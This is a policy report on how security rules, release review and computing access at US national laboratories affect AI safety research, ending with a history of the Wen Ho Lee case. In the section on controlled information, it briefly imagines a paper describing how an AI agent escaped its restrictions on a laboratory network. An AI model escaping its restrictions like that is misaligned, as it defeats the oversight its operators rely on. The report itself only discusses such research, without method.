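Neither Congress nor the department had extended the ban to the Office of Science laboratories by late November 2026. In 2024, then-Senator Marco Rubio proposed a version of the ban for all seventeen laboratories, but Congress rejected it and instead updated the department's screening of foreign visitors at every laboratory. MeriTalk reports that in 2025 Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science, urged senators to expand the ban beyond the weapons laboratories.

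Republican Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced a bill to do so, the *GATE Act of 2025* (2025), in March 2025. In January 2026 they and nine colleagues asked the Energy Secretary to act without waiting for Congress. According to *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), from Cotton's office, they were particularly worried about Chinese access to American AI research.

A House version followed in August. The bill would add Cuba to the four banned countries and cancel researchers' existing approvals, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). A Chinese student halfway through a project at Berkeley would lose access unless the Energy Secretary granted a waiver.

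Another proposal, Representative Austin Scott's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would cut off a laboratory's 2027 funding from the department if the laboratory let visitors from countries of concern into non-public areas. Permanent residents and people who work for the department or the laboratory's contractor would be exempt. Scott offered the amendment in June to the fiscal year 2027 defence bill, which negotiators were still finishing in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

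These proposals would affect many people. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, had access to the national laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023. *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mike Lee, reports that in fiscal year 2025 Chinese citizens made about 1,900 short visits, held about 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs, and used the laboratories' user facilities, on site or remotely, more than 5,000 times.

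The senators took these numbers from the department but did not report the two kinds of laboratory separately. The Office of Science laboratories probably account for most of the total, because the weapons laboratories stopped admitting most Chinese citizens halfway through that year. Adding the figures together could count the same person more than once, if that person visited several times or used a facility while on an assignment.

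The November 2026 elections may have made a wider ban less likely. Lee's office blames Democrats for holding up the Senate bill in committee, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Democrats won both chambers and will take over the committees in January 2027. Universities and scientific societies have also resisted such measures with some success. Several opposed a bill to deny federal grants to researchers with broadly defined foreign ties, and Congress left it out of the 2026 defence act, AIP reported.

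But Democratic control offers little guarantee against a similar amendment. President Biden's administration objected to the weapons-laboratory ban in June 2024, arguing that the department already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024). Democrats held both the Senate and the White House at the time, but the ban still became law six months later in the yearly defence act.

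### Clearances and computer accounts

A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that someone may see classified information when a job requires it. The Energy Department has two main kinds, L and Q, and Q gives access to the more sensitive nuclear weapons data. Clearances normally require US citizenship. Open safety research should not require a clearance at either kind of laboratory, but many staff jobs at the weapons laboratories do, which limits whom a team could hire there.

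Whether a researcher needs a clearance depends largely on which computer they use. Livermore Computing, the laboratory's supercomputing centre, divides its machines among an open network, a classified network and a smaller network for secret national security information. Tuolumne is on the open network, while El Capitan, Livermore's largest machine, is on the classified network and requires a Q clearance.

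An outside researcher who wants an account on Livermore's open network first takes an online training course. A host at the laboratory then requests a username, then an account and access to a particular machine. If the researcher is not a US citizen, the host also files a visitor-tracking form. Staff from Los Alamos and Sandia can use a simpler form, as can researchers at nine universities that are partners in the NNSA's simulation programme. An AI safety group at one of those universities, such as Stanford or MIT, might find this route easier if its work fitted the partnership.

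Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne run open research, so their users need an award of computer time and a user agreement but not a clearance. The account process matters less than at Livermore because outside researchers are the machines' main users and do not need an invitation from a staff member.

The vetting planned for the Genesis Mission may narrow this difference. The DOE Office of Science's *Safeguards and Security*, part of the 2027 budget request, includes money to vet people who want to use the American Science Cloud.

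### What can hold up a paper

A laboratory may delay or withhold a team's results for several reasons, the most serious of which is classification. Officials can classify information if its release could damage national security, but most information about designing nuclear weapons is secret by law from the moment it exists. An evaluation that drew a correct weapon-design detail out of a chatbot could therefore produce secret material even if nobody on the team had a clearance.

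Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy forbids publishing freely, is harder to predict. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* lists several kinds that require extra checks on foreign researchers, including unclassified nuclear information, details of critical energy infrastructure and weaknesses in information systems. The last kind could cover some safety research. For example, a paper on how an AI agent escaped its restrictions on a laboratory network might describe a weakness that an attacker could use. The team could probably still publish the general finding, but might have to wait until the laboratory had fixed the problem.

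Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technologies to foreigners, including foreign colleagues in the United States. They generally do not cover published research, so they are more likely to cause trouble during a project, when the team is sharing unpublished code, than when it submits a paper.

A company and a laboratory that sign a cooperative research agreement can keep some of the results confidential for up to five years. This would be a poor arrangement if the team is testing the company's own model. The contract should instead give the company a fixed period to check for trade secrets, but no power to remove conclusions it dislikes.

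### Release review

An author at Los Alamos National Laboratory submits a finished paper through an online system called RASSTI. Papers approved for the public receive an LA-UR number (UR means "unlimited release"). Unclassified but controlled papers receive an LA-CP number and go only to suitable readers. A separate system, ROSY, handles proposals, incomplete drafts and other material that needs a classification check but no number.

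A paper with a Los Alamos co-author must go through this process even if all the work took place elsewhere. A university team that invited one scientist from the laboratory to help with an interpretability study would therefore have to wait for the laboratory's approval before publishing. Team members can exchange technical material after only a classification check, but the laboratory recommends getting a number if the material might be shared beyond the team.

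Software goes through a separate review, using the laboratory's system for recording inventions. A team could receive permission to publish its paper while still waiting for permission to release its code, so it should submit both at the same time. The laboratory's guidance does not set a deadline for either review.

Livermore and Sandia also review papers before release and give them report numbers, which begin with LLNL and SAND. The Office of Science laboratories review their own employees' papers too, but a university researcher who uses Frontier, Oak Ridge's supercomputer, usually publishes through the university and acknowledges the laboratory in the paper. Outside users who intend to publish generally pay nothing for computer time, while those who want to keep their results private pay the full cost.

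Review is likely to be simplest at Berkeley, which does no classified research. OSTI's *STI Program for Classified & Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI)*, a factsheet from the office that archives the department's research reports, lists the sites that have a contact for classified and controlled nuclear reports. The list includes Argonne, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and the three weapons laboratories, but not Berkeley.

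Oak Ridge is in between. Its classification reviews have risen by 94 percent since 2021, according to the DOE Office of Science. The office attributes the heavier workload at its laboratories to more national security work and to a federal requirement to digitise millions of pages of old scientific documents, which reviewers must check first. Checking these documents may leave reviewers less time for AI papers.

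### Directive 189 and public access

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued on 21 September 1985, is the main federal policy against informal restrictions on research. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Under the directive, if the government needs to control the results of fundamental research it has funded for national security reasons, it should classify them. Otherwise, it should not restrict the work or its publication unless a statute requires it to. The directive covers laboratories as well as universities, so it could protect an interpretability project at Livermore as readily as one at Berkeley.

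The directive makes an exception for statutes, so its protection does not override export controls or nuclear secrecy laws. A president can replace the directive, and a researcher would struggle to enforce it in court. The protection also depends on the team staying free to publish. If the team accepts a contract that lets a sponsor veto its papers, the work may no longer count as fundamental research.

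Directive 189 helps less with foreign collaborators. The 2026 access order lists it as a reference and uses some of its language. Under the order, foreign researchers do not need approval to see information that the laboratory has documented it will publish and share broadly. But this exemption does not cover site entry or work on sensitive subjects. The matrix can therefore limit who takes part in an unclassified project even when there is no reason to classify the resulting paper.

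The Department of Energy has changed its treatment of publishable research several times. In January 2017 it exempted university research from foreign-national approval if the researchers intended to publish. COGR, an association of research institutions, thanked the department for the exemption in its *Letter to DOE* (2017). Berkeley Lab dates the exemption to late 2017 and records that it ended in December 2019. The department later loosened the rule again. Its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Change Chart* shows that it expanded an exemption for information already public to include work that researchers had documented for publication.

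A senator at a 2025 U.S. Senate hearing claimed that President Trump had tightened access to the laboratories in his first term and that President Biden had loosened it. The 2019 change fits that account. The access rules may therefore change with a new administration during a project that lasts several years.

The department's public-access policy applies to both kinds of laboratory. Under its 2023 plan, researchers must make the accepted version of a journal article free to read as soon as the journal publishes it, and share the data behind the results where they can. This helps outsiders check safety research. But the policy takes effect only after a paper has passed release review, so it does not give a Los Alamos scientist the right to publish. It also does not clearly require anyone to release a trained model.

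### Rules and habits

Los Alamos attaches a notice to its papers saying that it "strongly supports academic freedom and a researcher's right to publish". The sentence appears in Los Alamos National Laboratory's handbook for classification reviewers (2018), so the people who decide what to withhold have presumably seen it. But a standard notice is weak evidence of how they treat a difficult paper.

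Practice can differ from the written rules. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* concerns an anonymous complaint that a Los Alamos employee posed as an authorised classification reviewer for more than a year. In one example, the employee marked a document as controlled nuclear information. The inspectors made four recommendations to ensure that only authorised people conducted reviews. The case shows that an author cannot always assume a restrictive marking is valid, although a single case does not show that the problem was common.

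Some effects of security would leave no record. A scientist might avoid inviting a Chinese collaborator because the paperwork is tiresome, or drop a paragraph before a reviewer could object. Review panels have asked scientists about burdens of this kind. A team could also ask a prospective host what its median review time is for AI papers and what share of them reviewers changed or refused.

### Restricting results after the work is done

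Officials could classify a project's trained model or test results after the work is finished but before release. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, lets them classify material that the government produced or controls, and they need not decide before the work begins. The order forbids them to classify basic scientific research with no clear connection to national security, which should protect most interpretability work.

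The risk depends on what the team finds. A classification officer is very unlikely to be interested in a map of how a model processes grammar, but would immediately be interested in a method for making the model give accurate advice on enriching uranium. If a team trained an ordinary language model in several sizes and found that the largest was unexpectedly good at breaking into computers, officials could try to restrict that version even though they had not objected to the smaller ones.

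Export rules for model weights have changed quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted models whose weights were openly available. The exemption would have helped a team that had already published its model, but not one still waiting for approval. In May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. A three-year project could easily begin under one policy and end under another.

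Rules on collaborators can also change during a project. Berkeley Lab warns that its list of sensitive subjects may change. Under its 2026 order, the department let foreign researchers keep their existing approvals but required them to meet the new matrix rules at their next renewal. A team member could therefore lose access to unpublished results while the rest of the team remained free to publish them.

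Restricting work is much less effective after it has been published. A laboratory can remove a model from its website and tell employees not to discuss it, but it cannot recall copies that outsiders have downloaded. The fear of restriction is therefore justified mainly for unreleased work.

A team can reduce the risk by agreeing with reviewers at the start on which results would need a closer look, and by releasing code and intermediate versions of its models during the project. Los Alamos's guidance is unclear on whether trained weights count as software or scientific data, so a team there should settle that before training begins. University researchers using an Office of Science machine are still subject to secrecy and export laws, but they depend less on the laboratory's permission to release their work because they can usually keep copies of their open work on their own computers throughout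 the project.

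## What happened to the supercomputers at each kind of laboratory

In April 2024 Los Alamos opened Venado, a supercomputer designed for AI, and for about a year its researchers used it for unclassified science. In May 2025 the laboratory announced that it was moving the machine to a classified network. Such a move can end an open project even if the laboratory follows every rule on foreign visitors and release review. A safety team therefore needs to know how likely a move is and how much warning it would get.

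### Venado's year in the open

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado around 2,560 Nvidia chips that each pair an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. The weapons programme and the laboratory's science side both paid for it. In its first year, researchers used it to study new materials, disease and the electricity grid. One team trained a model with three billion parameters to predict how materials break, at a time when most scientific AI models had fewer than a million.

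Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) reported both that result and the move to the classified network. In it, Mark Chadwick, who directs the laboratory's simulation and computing work, said the plan "has always been to move it to the secure network" and that the move had come quickly because AI was advancing so fast. By 28 August 2025, Venado was running o3, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), researchers from all three weapons laboratories now share the machine for national security work, such as studying how plutonium ages and checking guardrails against biological threats.

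HPE, which made Venado, gave a slightly different account of its origins in October 2025, calling it a system "initially designated" for unclassified research. That wording is compatible with a later move but doesn't suggest that the laboratory intended one from the start.

Staff interviews from July 2024 are better evidence than either account because they predate the move. In Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch*, Jim Lujan, the laboratory's supercomputing programme manager, said that one aim in buying Venado was to eventually transfer "a portion of the system" to classified work. The laboratory had no timeline for putting classified information on it. Lujan called Venado the main large machine for unclassified AI and expected the laboratory to run classified AI on other systems as well. OpenAI's models were not going to run on Venado.

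Los Alamos did plan some classified use of Venado, so Chadwick's "always" is partly right. But in 2024 staff described plans for only part of the machine and did not specify a date. Ten months later, the laboratory announced Venado's move without mentioning any part that would stay open.

If a safety team had asked about access to Venado in July 2024 and started a three-year training study that October, it would have received an honest answer but lost the machine about seven months into the study. The weapons programme had helped to pay for Venado and so had a claim on it, which the team could have recognised as a warning sign.

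### Chicoma, Vision and the gap between them

Los Alamos kept another supercomputer, Chicoma, for open science. The team studying how materials break had already run most of its physics simulations there and used Venado to train its largest models. The team found that much smaller models sometimes worked well enough. An interpretability team with modest needs might therefore have been able to work on Chicoma after the move, but a team comparing models at several sizes would probably have had to drop the biggest ones.

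The laboratory has pushed back its dates for replacing Venado. In August 2025 it planned to install another AI machine for basic research in 2026. In October it announced Vision, a machine for this purpose, which it expected to be running in 2027 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). In July 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 for the full deployment of Vision and its classified counterpart, Mission. Researchers doing open AI work at Los Alamos could therefore go one and a half to three and a half years without a local replacement for Venado.

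Mission will run only classified work and replace an older weapons supercomputer called Crossroads. Mission's first part, Starlight, is due in late 2026. Vision will have similar AI capabilities but will serve unclassified projects, including those the director funds through LDRD. A third system, Veritas, will arrive alongside them and also serve LDRD projects. The laboratory warned when it announced Mission and Vision that both depended on congressional funding.

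Buying separate machines should make open access less likely to be withdrawn than it was on Venado, because weapons researchers will have an equally modern system of their own. Los Alamos describes Vision as "available for unclassified work", but that description doesn't commit the laboratory to keeping it available for any set period. NNSA (2026) also presents both machines as part of the urgent partnerships that the Genesis Mission calls for. A university group would still need a Los Alamos scientist with a funded project to bring it in. Before committing to a long experiment on Vision, the group could ask for a minimum notice period and the right to take its models away if the laboratory changed the machine's use.

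### Livermore's smaller open machine

Livermore has paired a large machine for weapons work, El Capitan, with a smaller unclassified one of the same design, Tuolumne. El Capitan has a peak speed of 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 billion billion calculations per second, and Tuolumne reaches 288 petaflops, about a tenth of that.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had paired a classified supercomputer with an unclassified one before. Its *Description of Facilities and Resources* lists an earlier pair, Sierra and the unclassified Lassen, at 125 and 23 petaflops. Tuolumne has 10 percent of El Capitan's speed, down from about 18 percent for Lassen relative to Sierra, but it is more than twelve times as fast as Lassen. Two generations of paired machines are better evidence of a lasting commitment to open computing than Venado's single year of open use. Weapons scientists also have less reason to take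 over Tuolumne because they already have ten times as much computing power on the same kind of chip.

Even so, Tuolumne is mainly for Livermore's own researchers and their partners. Through its Grand Challenge programme, a yearly competition, the laboratory awards unclassified computing time to Livermore principal investigators and their teams. *Computing Grand Challenge Program for Open Science*, by Hill, Pankajakshan and colleagues, reports that the programme awarded more than five million node-hours across several machines in 2025. A node-hour is one hour of work by one node, a section of the computer with its own processors and memory. The five largest awards went to projects on subjects such as drug design against a dangerous pathogen, the atmospheres of distant planets and the structure of atomic nuclei. Some of these projects used machine learning, but none was about understanding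 AI itself.

Reviewers consider the science, the computing plan, the quality of outside collaborations and how well the work fits the laboratory's strategy. The last criterion could help an interpretability project as long as Livermore cares about the reliability of its own AI. Winners must reapply every year.

Some other routes give more dependable access to computer time. A scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with LDRD funding can request computer time along with the grant, and the laboratory lets the allocation last as long as the project. Projects with outside collaborators can buy a block of time, which lasts until they use it up, or invest in a machine and keep a share of it for as long as it runs. Investing in a machine might suit a foundation that wants to support several years of safety research through a Livermore team, but it would need a clear contract on what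 happens if the machine moves to another network.

### Competing for time on Frontier and Aurora

Outside researchers can apply directly for time on Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The two main competitions are INCITE, for very large projects, and the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which accepts a wider range of sizes and gives more weight to the Department of Energy's priorities. Each computing centre's director can also award discretionary time throughout the year.

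| Route | Share of each machine | Size of award in node-hours | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Usually 500,000 to 2 million | Managers of the programme and the two centres |
| ALCC | 10% to 30% | Up to 2 million | Programme managers in the department |
| Director's discretionary time | Most or all of the rest | Smaller projects and trial runs | The computing centre |

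Applicants to INCITE and ALCC do not need funding from the department. INCITE also accepts teams based outside the United States, and ALCC accepts researchers from universities, companies and government agencies without a departmental sponsor. A safety group with a foundation grant could therefore apply on the same terms as a physicist with an Office of Science grant.

INCITE sends each proposal to a panel of international experts in its field, while staff at the computing centres check whether the team can use the machine efficiently. The programme's managers then choose projects mainly by the panel's rankings. For 2026, the programme received 143 proposals and supported 75 projects, according to the centre that runs Frontier (OLCF, 2026). That suggests a success rate of about half, although the rate for newcomers may be lower if the total includes renewals of earlier awards. The programme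 sets aside a tenth of its computing time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and 14 of them won awards.

The winners included a University of Michigan project to build AI models for materials science, which received a million node-hours on Aurora. Mitchell Wood of Sandia received a million node-hours on Frontier to study radiation-resistant alloys. A scientist at a weapons laboratory who wants to do open research can therefore compete for time on an Office of Science machine, and may find it a safer choice than a machine at their own laboratory.

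Frontier users must agree to make their "best efforts to publish" in an open journal or conference unless they pay for private use. Publication is therefore the normal outcome of using the machine, whereas a Los Alamos paper must pass release review before it can be published.

Frontier's rules would still prevent some safety research. OLCF bans classified and controlled nuclear information from its machines, along with any work on designing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A team testing whether a model can help with nuclear weapons would have to work elsewhere. OLCF also forbids users to introduce malicious software, so researchers who wanted to test an AI system's hacking skills would first need to agree the details with its security staff, who can monitor everything users do.

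Reviewers check each year whether a multi-year INCITE project has met its milestones and whether its scope has changed. This is reasonable for a long simulation but could be awkward for interpretability researchers who change direction. They would be better off writing milestones about the models they will train and release than about the explanations they expect to find.

### How priorities affect open time

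Neither Frontier nor Aurora has made a move like Venado's. Frontier debuted in May 2022, and OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) still offers up to 60 percent of it to open competition. Aurora opened to researchers in January 2025, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025), and the same call includes it. OLCF bans classified data, so officials could not easily put secret weapons work on Frontier without first rewriting that rule.

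The department has less visible ways to influence who gets computing time. The clearest is ALCC, whose purposes include serving the department's mission and responding to national emergencies. Outside experts review the proposals, but the department's own programme managers choose among them as a group, and DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* lists "responsiveness to DOE and National priorities" among the grounds for an award. The managers could favour Genesis projects over equally good safety research without breaking any rule. ALCC's share of each machine can also vary from 10 to 30 percent, so this more directed part could grow at the expense of discretionary time.

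All of this affects who wins computing time in the next round. That is a much smaller risk than losing a machine halfway through an experiment, though a three-year ALCC project must win renewal each year.

Teams that fall behind can lose computing time mid-year. For the round that began in July 2026, the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets a first check on 1 November. A project that has used less than 10 percent of its hours loses a quarter of the remainder, and one that has used between 10 and 25 percent loses 15 percent. Another check follows in March. The penalty is harsher for INCITE projects on Frontier, which can lose up to three-quarters of their remaining time if they have used less than 10 percent by September. These reductions are meant to keep expensive machines busy, and a well-prepared team can avoid them by starting early.

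### The new AI machines

The Office of Science's newer machines may follow different rules. The timeline in DOE Office of Science's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) includes Discovery, the next main system at Oak Ridge, and Doudna, the next at Berkeley. It also includes three systems that the department is developing with companies: Lux at Oak Ridge with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne with Oracle and Nvidia.

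The latest INCITE and ALCC calls do not offer time on any of these five machines. ALCC covers Frontier, Aurora, Polaris (a smaller Argonne system) and Perlmutter (Berkeley's current machine). The calls therefore do not show how each new system will be divided among open competition, the Genesis Mission and the partner companies.

Discovery and Doudna will probably keep much of the existing arrangement, since they belong to centres that have run open competitions for years. The other three are harder to predict, because a company that helps to provide a machine will presumably expect something in return, and Genesis needs computing power to train the models it has promised. Solstice may therefore not match Aurora's 60 percent share for outside researchers. Until the department publishes how much of each new machine will be open to outside researchers, a safety team should plan around Frontier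 or Aurora and not rely on getting time on the others.

### A university team applies to Oak Ridge

Suppose a university team wants to train a language model and publish it as a testbed for interpretability. It will release the training data, the code and copies of the model saved throughout training, so that other researchers can study how the model's internal workings develop. The team needs 128 Frontier nodes for 20 days:

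128 nodes × 20 days × 24 hours = 61,440 node-hours.

One member of the team is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence.

INCITE is the wrong competition for the team. It expects awards of at least 500,000 node-hours and advises anyone asking for less than a fifth of the average award to consider other routes, unless they can make a strong case for needing a machine of this class. Even if the average award were only 500,000 node-hours, the threshold would be 100,000, well above the team's request.

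The team could ask for discretionary time at any time of year. If the centre cannot spare that much, a small discretionary award would at least let the team test its code and gather evidence for an ALCC proposal. The ALCC request would be well under the programme's limit. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lists a pool of 20 million node-hours on Frontier and a maximum request of two million, and the team would need 0.3 percent of the pool.

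For the 2026 round, ALCC proposals were due on 26 January, with decisions in late May and access from 1 July. The team's proposal would be weakest on its fit with the department's priorities. The team could argue that scientists need ways to check the AI models that Genesis is building, and that a fully documented model is a good place to develop them. This argument is fair, but it might not be decisive for a programme manager with a fusion project to support.

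If the proposal succeeds, the university signs a user agreement and the members apply for accounts. OLCF turns away citizens of a few countries, including Iran and North Korea, but not China, so the Chinese member can apply. Access begins only after a background check, which may take a while. In December 2025, Jefferson Lab (2025), an Office of Science laboratory in Virginia, told its users that the department had lengthened vetting for people from China and several other countries.

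The team could also lose computer time if it delays. If the Chinese member is the engineer who knows the training code best, the others might decide to wait. Suppose that by 1 November the team has used only 3,000 node-hours on tests, about 5 percent of its award. The department then takes back a quarter of the remaining 58,440, or 14,610. That leaves 43,830, enough for only 14 days of training on 128 nodes. It would be safer for another member to learn the code and start on time.

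During training, the team has to preserve its own results, because Frontier's fast working storage has no backup and the centre deletes files there that nobody has opened for 90 days. The centre also deletes a project's remaining data 90 days after the project ends. The testbed is not very large. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 150 saved copies would need about 2.1 terabytes. The team can move the copies to a public archive as training proceeds and publish the paper through the university.

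The request therefore has a reasonable chance at Oak Ridge. It could lose the competition, and vetting could delay one member's access to the machine for months, but no rule excludes the project, that member or the plan to publish everything.

### The same request at Livermore

At Livermore, the team first has to find a staff scientist who wants to lead the project, because outsiders cannot enter the Grand Challenge competition alone. The team's request for 61,440 node-hours also falls between the smaller awards, which run from 25,000 to 50,000, and the larger ones, which run from 100,000 to 200,000. Tuolumne's chips are a generation newer than Frontier's, so the same training would probably need fewer node-hours and might fit into the smaller category. If it doesn't fit, the team could shorten the training, make a case for a larger award or buy the time.

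Tuolumne can handle the job. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory allows up to 256 nodes per job and 24 hours per run, so the team would save the model at least once a day and restart from the saved copy. But the job's 128 nodes would be almost 12 percent of the 1,100 available for long jobs, and other users might well object to one interpretability project using that many for nearly three weeks.

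The Chinese member's access is much less certain than at Oak Ridge. All foreign users need an approved computer security plan. According to a 2024 Livermore page, the laboratory does not routinely let citizens of sensitive countries use its most powerful machines on the "yellow" network, the more restricted of its unclassified networks. They can ask for access to some machines on the more open "green" network.

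Tuolumne is in the computing centre's Collaboration Zone. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Bulletin 465*, an older notice to users, the laboratory created the zone partly to improve access for outside researchers, including those from sensitive countries. That suggests the Chinese member could at least apply for a remote account. The laboratory would decide whether to approve the application, and the member would normally need a waiver from the Energy Secretary to enter the non-public parts of the site.

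The most likely good outcome is a project led by a Livermore scientist, with the university team as collaborators and the Chinese member working only on published material until the laboratory decides about their account. Because the Livermore scientist would be an author, the paper would also have to go through the laboratory's release review. A team that already had a close partner at Livermore might accept these conditions to get a good machine and an experienced colleague, but a team without one would probably never submit a proposal.

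## What review panels and history show about science under weapons-laboratory security

### One laboratory that became two

The Berkeley and Livermore laboratories began as one institution. Ernest Lawrence founded the Radiation Laboratory at the University of California in 1931. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of nuclear weapons, set up a branch of it at Livermore to help develop the hydrogen bomb. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993), by the laboratory's historian, describes this early period. The two sites formally separated in 1971, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Lawrence Livermore Laboratory*.

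Long before that, Livermore had taken most of the applied projects, including weapons design and a nuclear rocket, which left Berkeley free to concentrate on basic physics and do less classified research. Berkeley later added programmes in energy and the environment. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that it "no longer does classified work". At about that time, a faculty committee of the University of California Academic Senate reviewed the university's ties to the laboratories. It left Berkeley out of its report because the laboratory did no classified or weapons research.

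The same university managed both laboratories and Los Alamos throughout this period, so the contractor cannot be the reason one became open and the others did not. John Holdren, then a professor of energy at Berkeley, thought the university had almost no influence over the weapons laboratories. In the Los Angeles Times' *Regents Will Ask Selves*, he said that Washington decided which weapons to build and the laboratories decided how to build them. He also said that every major review had called for stronger university oversight, but it had never happened. Holdren was a critic of the arrangement, but his account fits how the two sites diverged. A safety team therefore could not rely on university management to keep its work open.

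The cultural differences between Berkeley and Livermore may partly reflect who chose to work at each laboratory, not just the effects of security. Scientists who wanted to design weapons could go to Livermore, and those who disliked secrecy could stay at Berkeley. Berkeley also became open partly because the government could put its secret work elsewhere. An Office of Science laboratory that takes on more classified projects could become less open, even if its overseer and contractor stay the same.

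Secrecy did not end scientific exchange at the weapons laboratories. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a "classified community" in which scientists at the national laboratories held secret conferences, circulated secret publications and sat on overlapping committees. He argues that during the Cold War they accepted these conditions out of patriotism and practicality. A similar community could help a team testing whether an AI model can help design a nuclear weapon, because cleared experts at another laboratory could check the team's marking scheme. It would be much less useful for interpretability, since many of the people best able to find a mistake work at universities and AI companies and have no clearance. Joining the classified community could also weaken a scientist's ties to the open one. Some Los Alamos and Sandia scientists recalled academics who refused to send draft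 papers to people doing classified work.

### The Wen Ho Lee case

The most thoroughly documented clash between open research and weapons security began with a 1988 Chinese document. American intelligence officials obtained it in 1995 and found that it contained designs similar to those of the W88, the newest American warhead. The FBI came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos. The story became public in early 1999, and the laboratory fired Lee that year.

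Prosecutors never charged Wen Ho Lee with espionage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, they indicted him in December 1999 on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. He spent nine months in solitary confinement without bail before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologised to him.

The government had good reason to worry about spying. In April 1999 the Director of Central Intelligence reported that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its weapons programme. But the FBI apparently decided that its investigation had focused too narrowly on one laboratory and one suspect. By October 2000 it had shifted much of its attention to the Defense Department and its contractors. By then the weapons laboratories had spent more than a year under new restrictions, partly because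 of a leak that may have come from elsewhere.

### The Rudman panel

In March 1999 President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, led a panel of four that included the physicist Sidney Drell. In three months the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed more than 700 documents. They also visited Oak Ridge, the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, and the three weapons laboratories.

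The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) concluded that the Department of Energy "embodied science at its best and security of secrets at its worst". The panel found that background investigations could take years, that the laboratories had periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost, and that foreign scientists on temporary assignments had sometimes supervised employees who held security clearances. The waiver rule in the 2026 access order now limits such supervision.

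The panel put most of the blame on management. Nine secretaries had led the department in 22 years, and officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. The panel therefore proposed moving weapons work into a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or an independent one outside it. It opposed giving the laboratories to the Defense Department. Congress chose the semi-autonomous version that September, and the NNSA opened on 1 March 2000.

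Rudman's panel praised the foreign scientists at the weapons laboratories and said some had made contributions so unusual that they were almost irreplaceable. It also warned that cutting the laboratories off from unclassified work with other scientists would harm both science and security in the long run. This evidence in the laboratories' favour carries some weight because the panel was otherwise scathing about them. However, the president had asked the panel to study security and management, and it did not assess the quality of the research in any detail, so its praise is weak evidence of whether Los Alamos did better open science than, for example, Argonne.

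The panel was not fully convinced by either the most dramatic claims of damage or the department's reassurances. It said the evidence on most alleged leaks supported "plausible inferences" but was not conclusive. Politicians and managers had to decide what to do about foreign researchers while the facts were uncertain, and many of their decisions affected people who had never worked with secrets.

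### What happened to open research

The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* describes the case of Joe Thompson, a physicist at Los Alamos. Although his research was unclassified, one of his foreign scientists had left by December 1999 because he no longer felt comfortable at the laboratory. Thompson had also withdrawn a job offer to a postdoctoral researcher he had spent almost a year recruiting, and a project with Russian scientists was on hold indefinitely.

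The main cause was a moratorium on new foreign scientists from sensitive countries such as China and Russia. Foreign scientists already at the laboratories could stay, and the Energy Secretary could waive the rule for individuals. But uncertainty also made scientists less willing to propose unclassified projects with foreign partners, or to hire postdoctoral researchers from countries that might face more restrictions later. Klaus Lackner, an acting associate director at Los Alamos, expected the laboratory to fill its vacancies but feared that the new recruits might not be as good.

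An interpretability team in Thompson's position could have kept its foreign members and continued to publish. But it would have struggled to replace anyone who left, and a planned replication with a foreign group might never have started. These losses would be hard to see from outside because the laboratory's safety project would still produce papers.

The moratorium was stricter than the House of Representatives had wanted that summer. In June 1999, during the scandal, the House voted to tighten security but rejected a ban on foreign scientists visiting the laboratories or working there on unclassified projects (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Congress has since become more willing to restrict foreign scientists, as the 2025 ban at the weapons laboratories shows.

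### Asian American scientists and the boycott

American citizens felt the effects too. In the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say*, employees described snide remarks and vague warnings from colleagues. Feng Gai, a researcher at Los Alamos, left for the University of Pennsylvania partly because of the Lee case. Another Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos decided to retire early and switch from classified to unclassified work.

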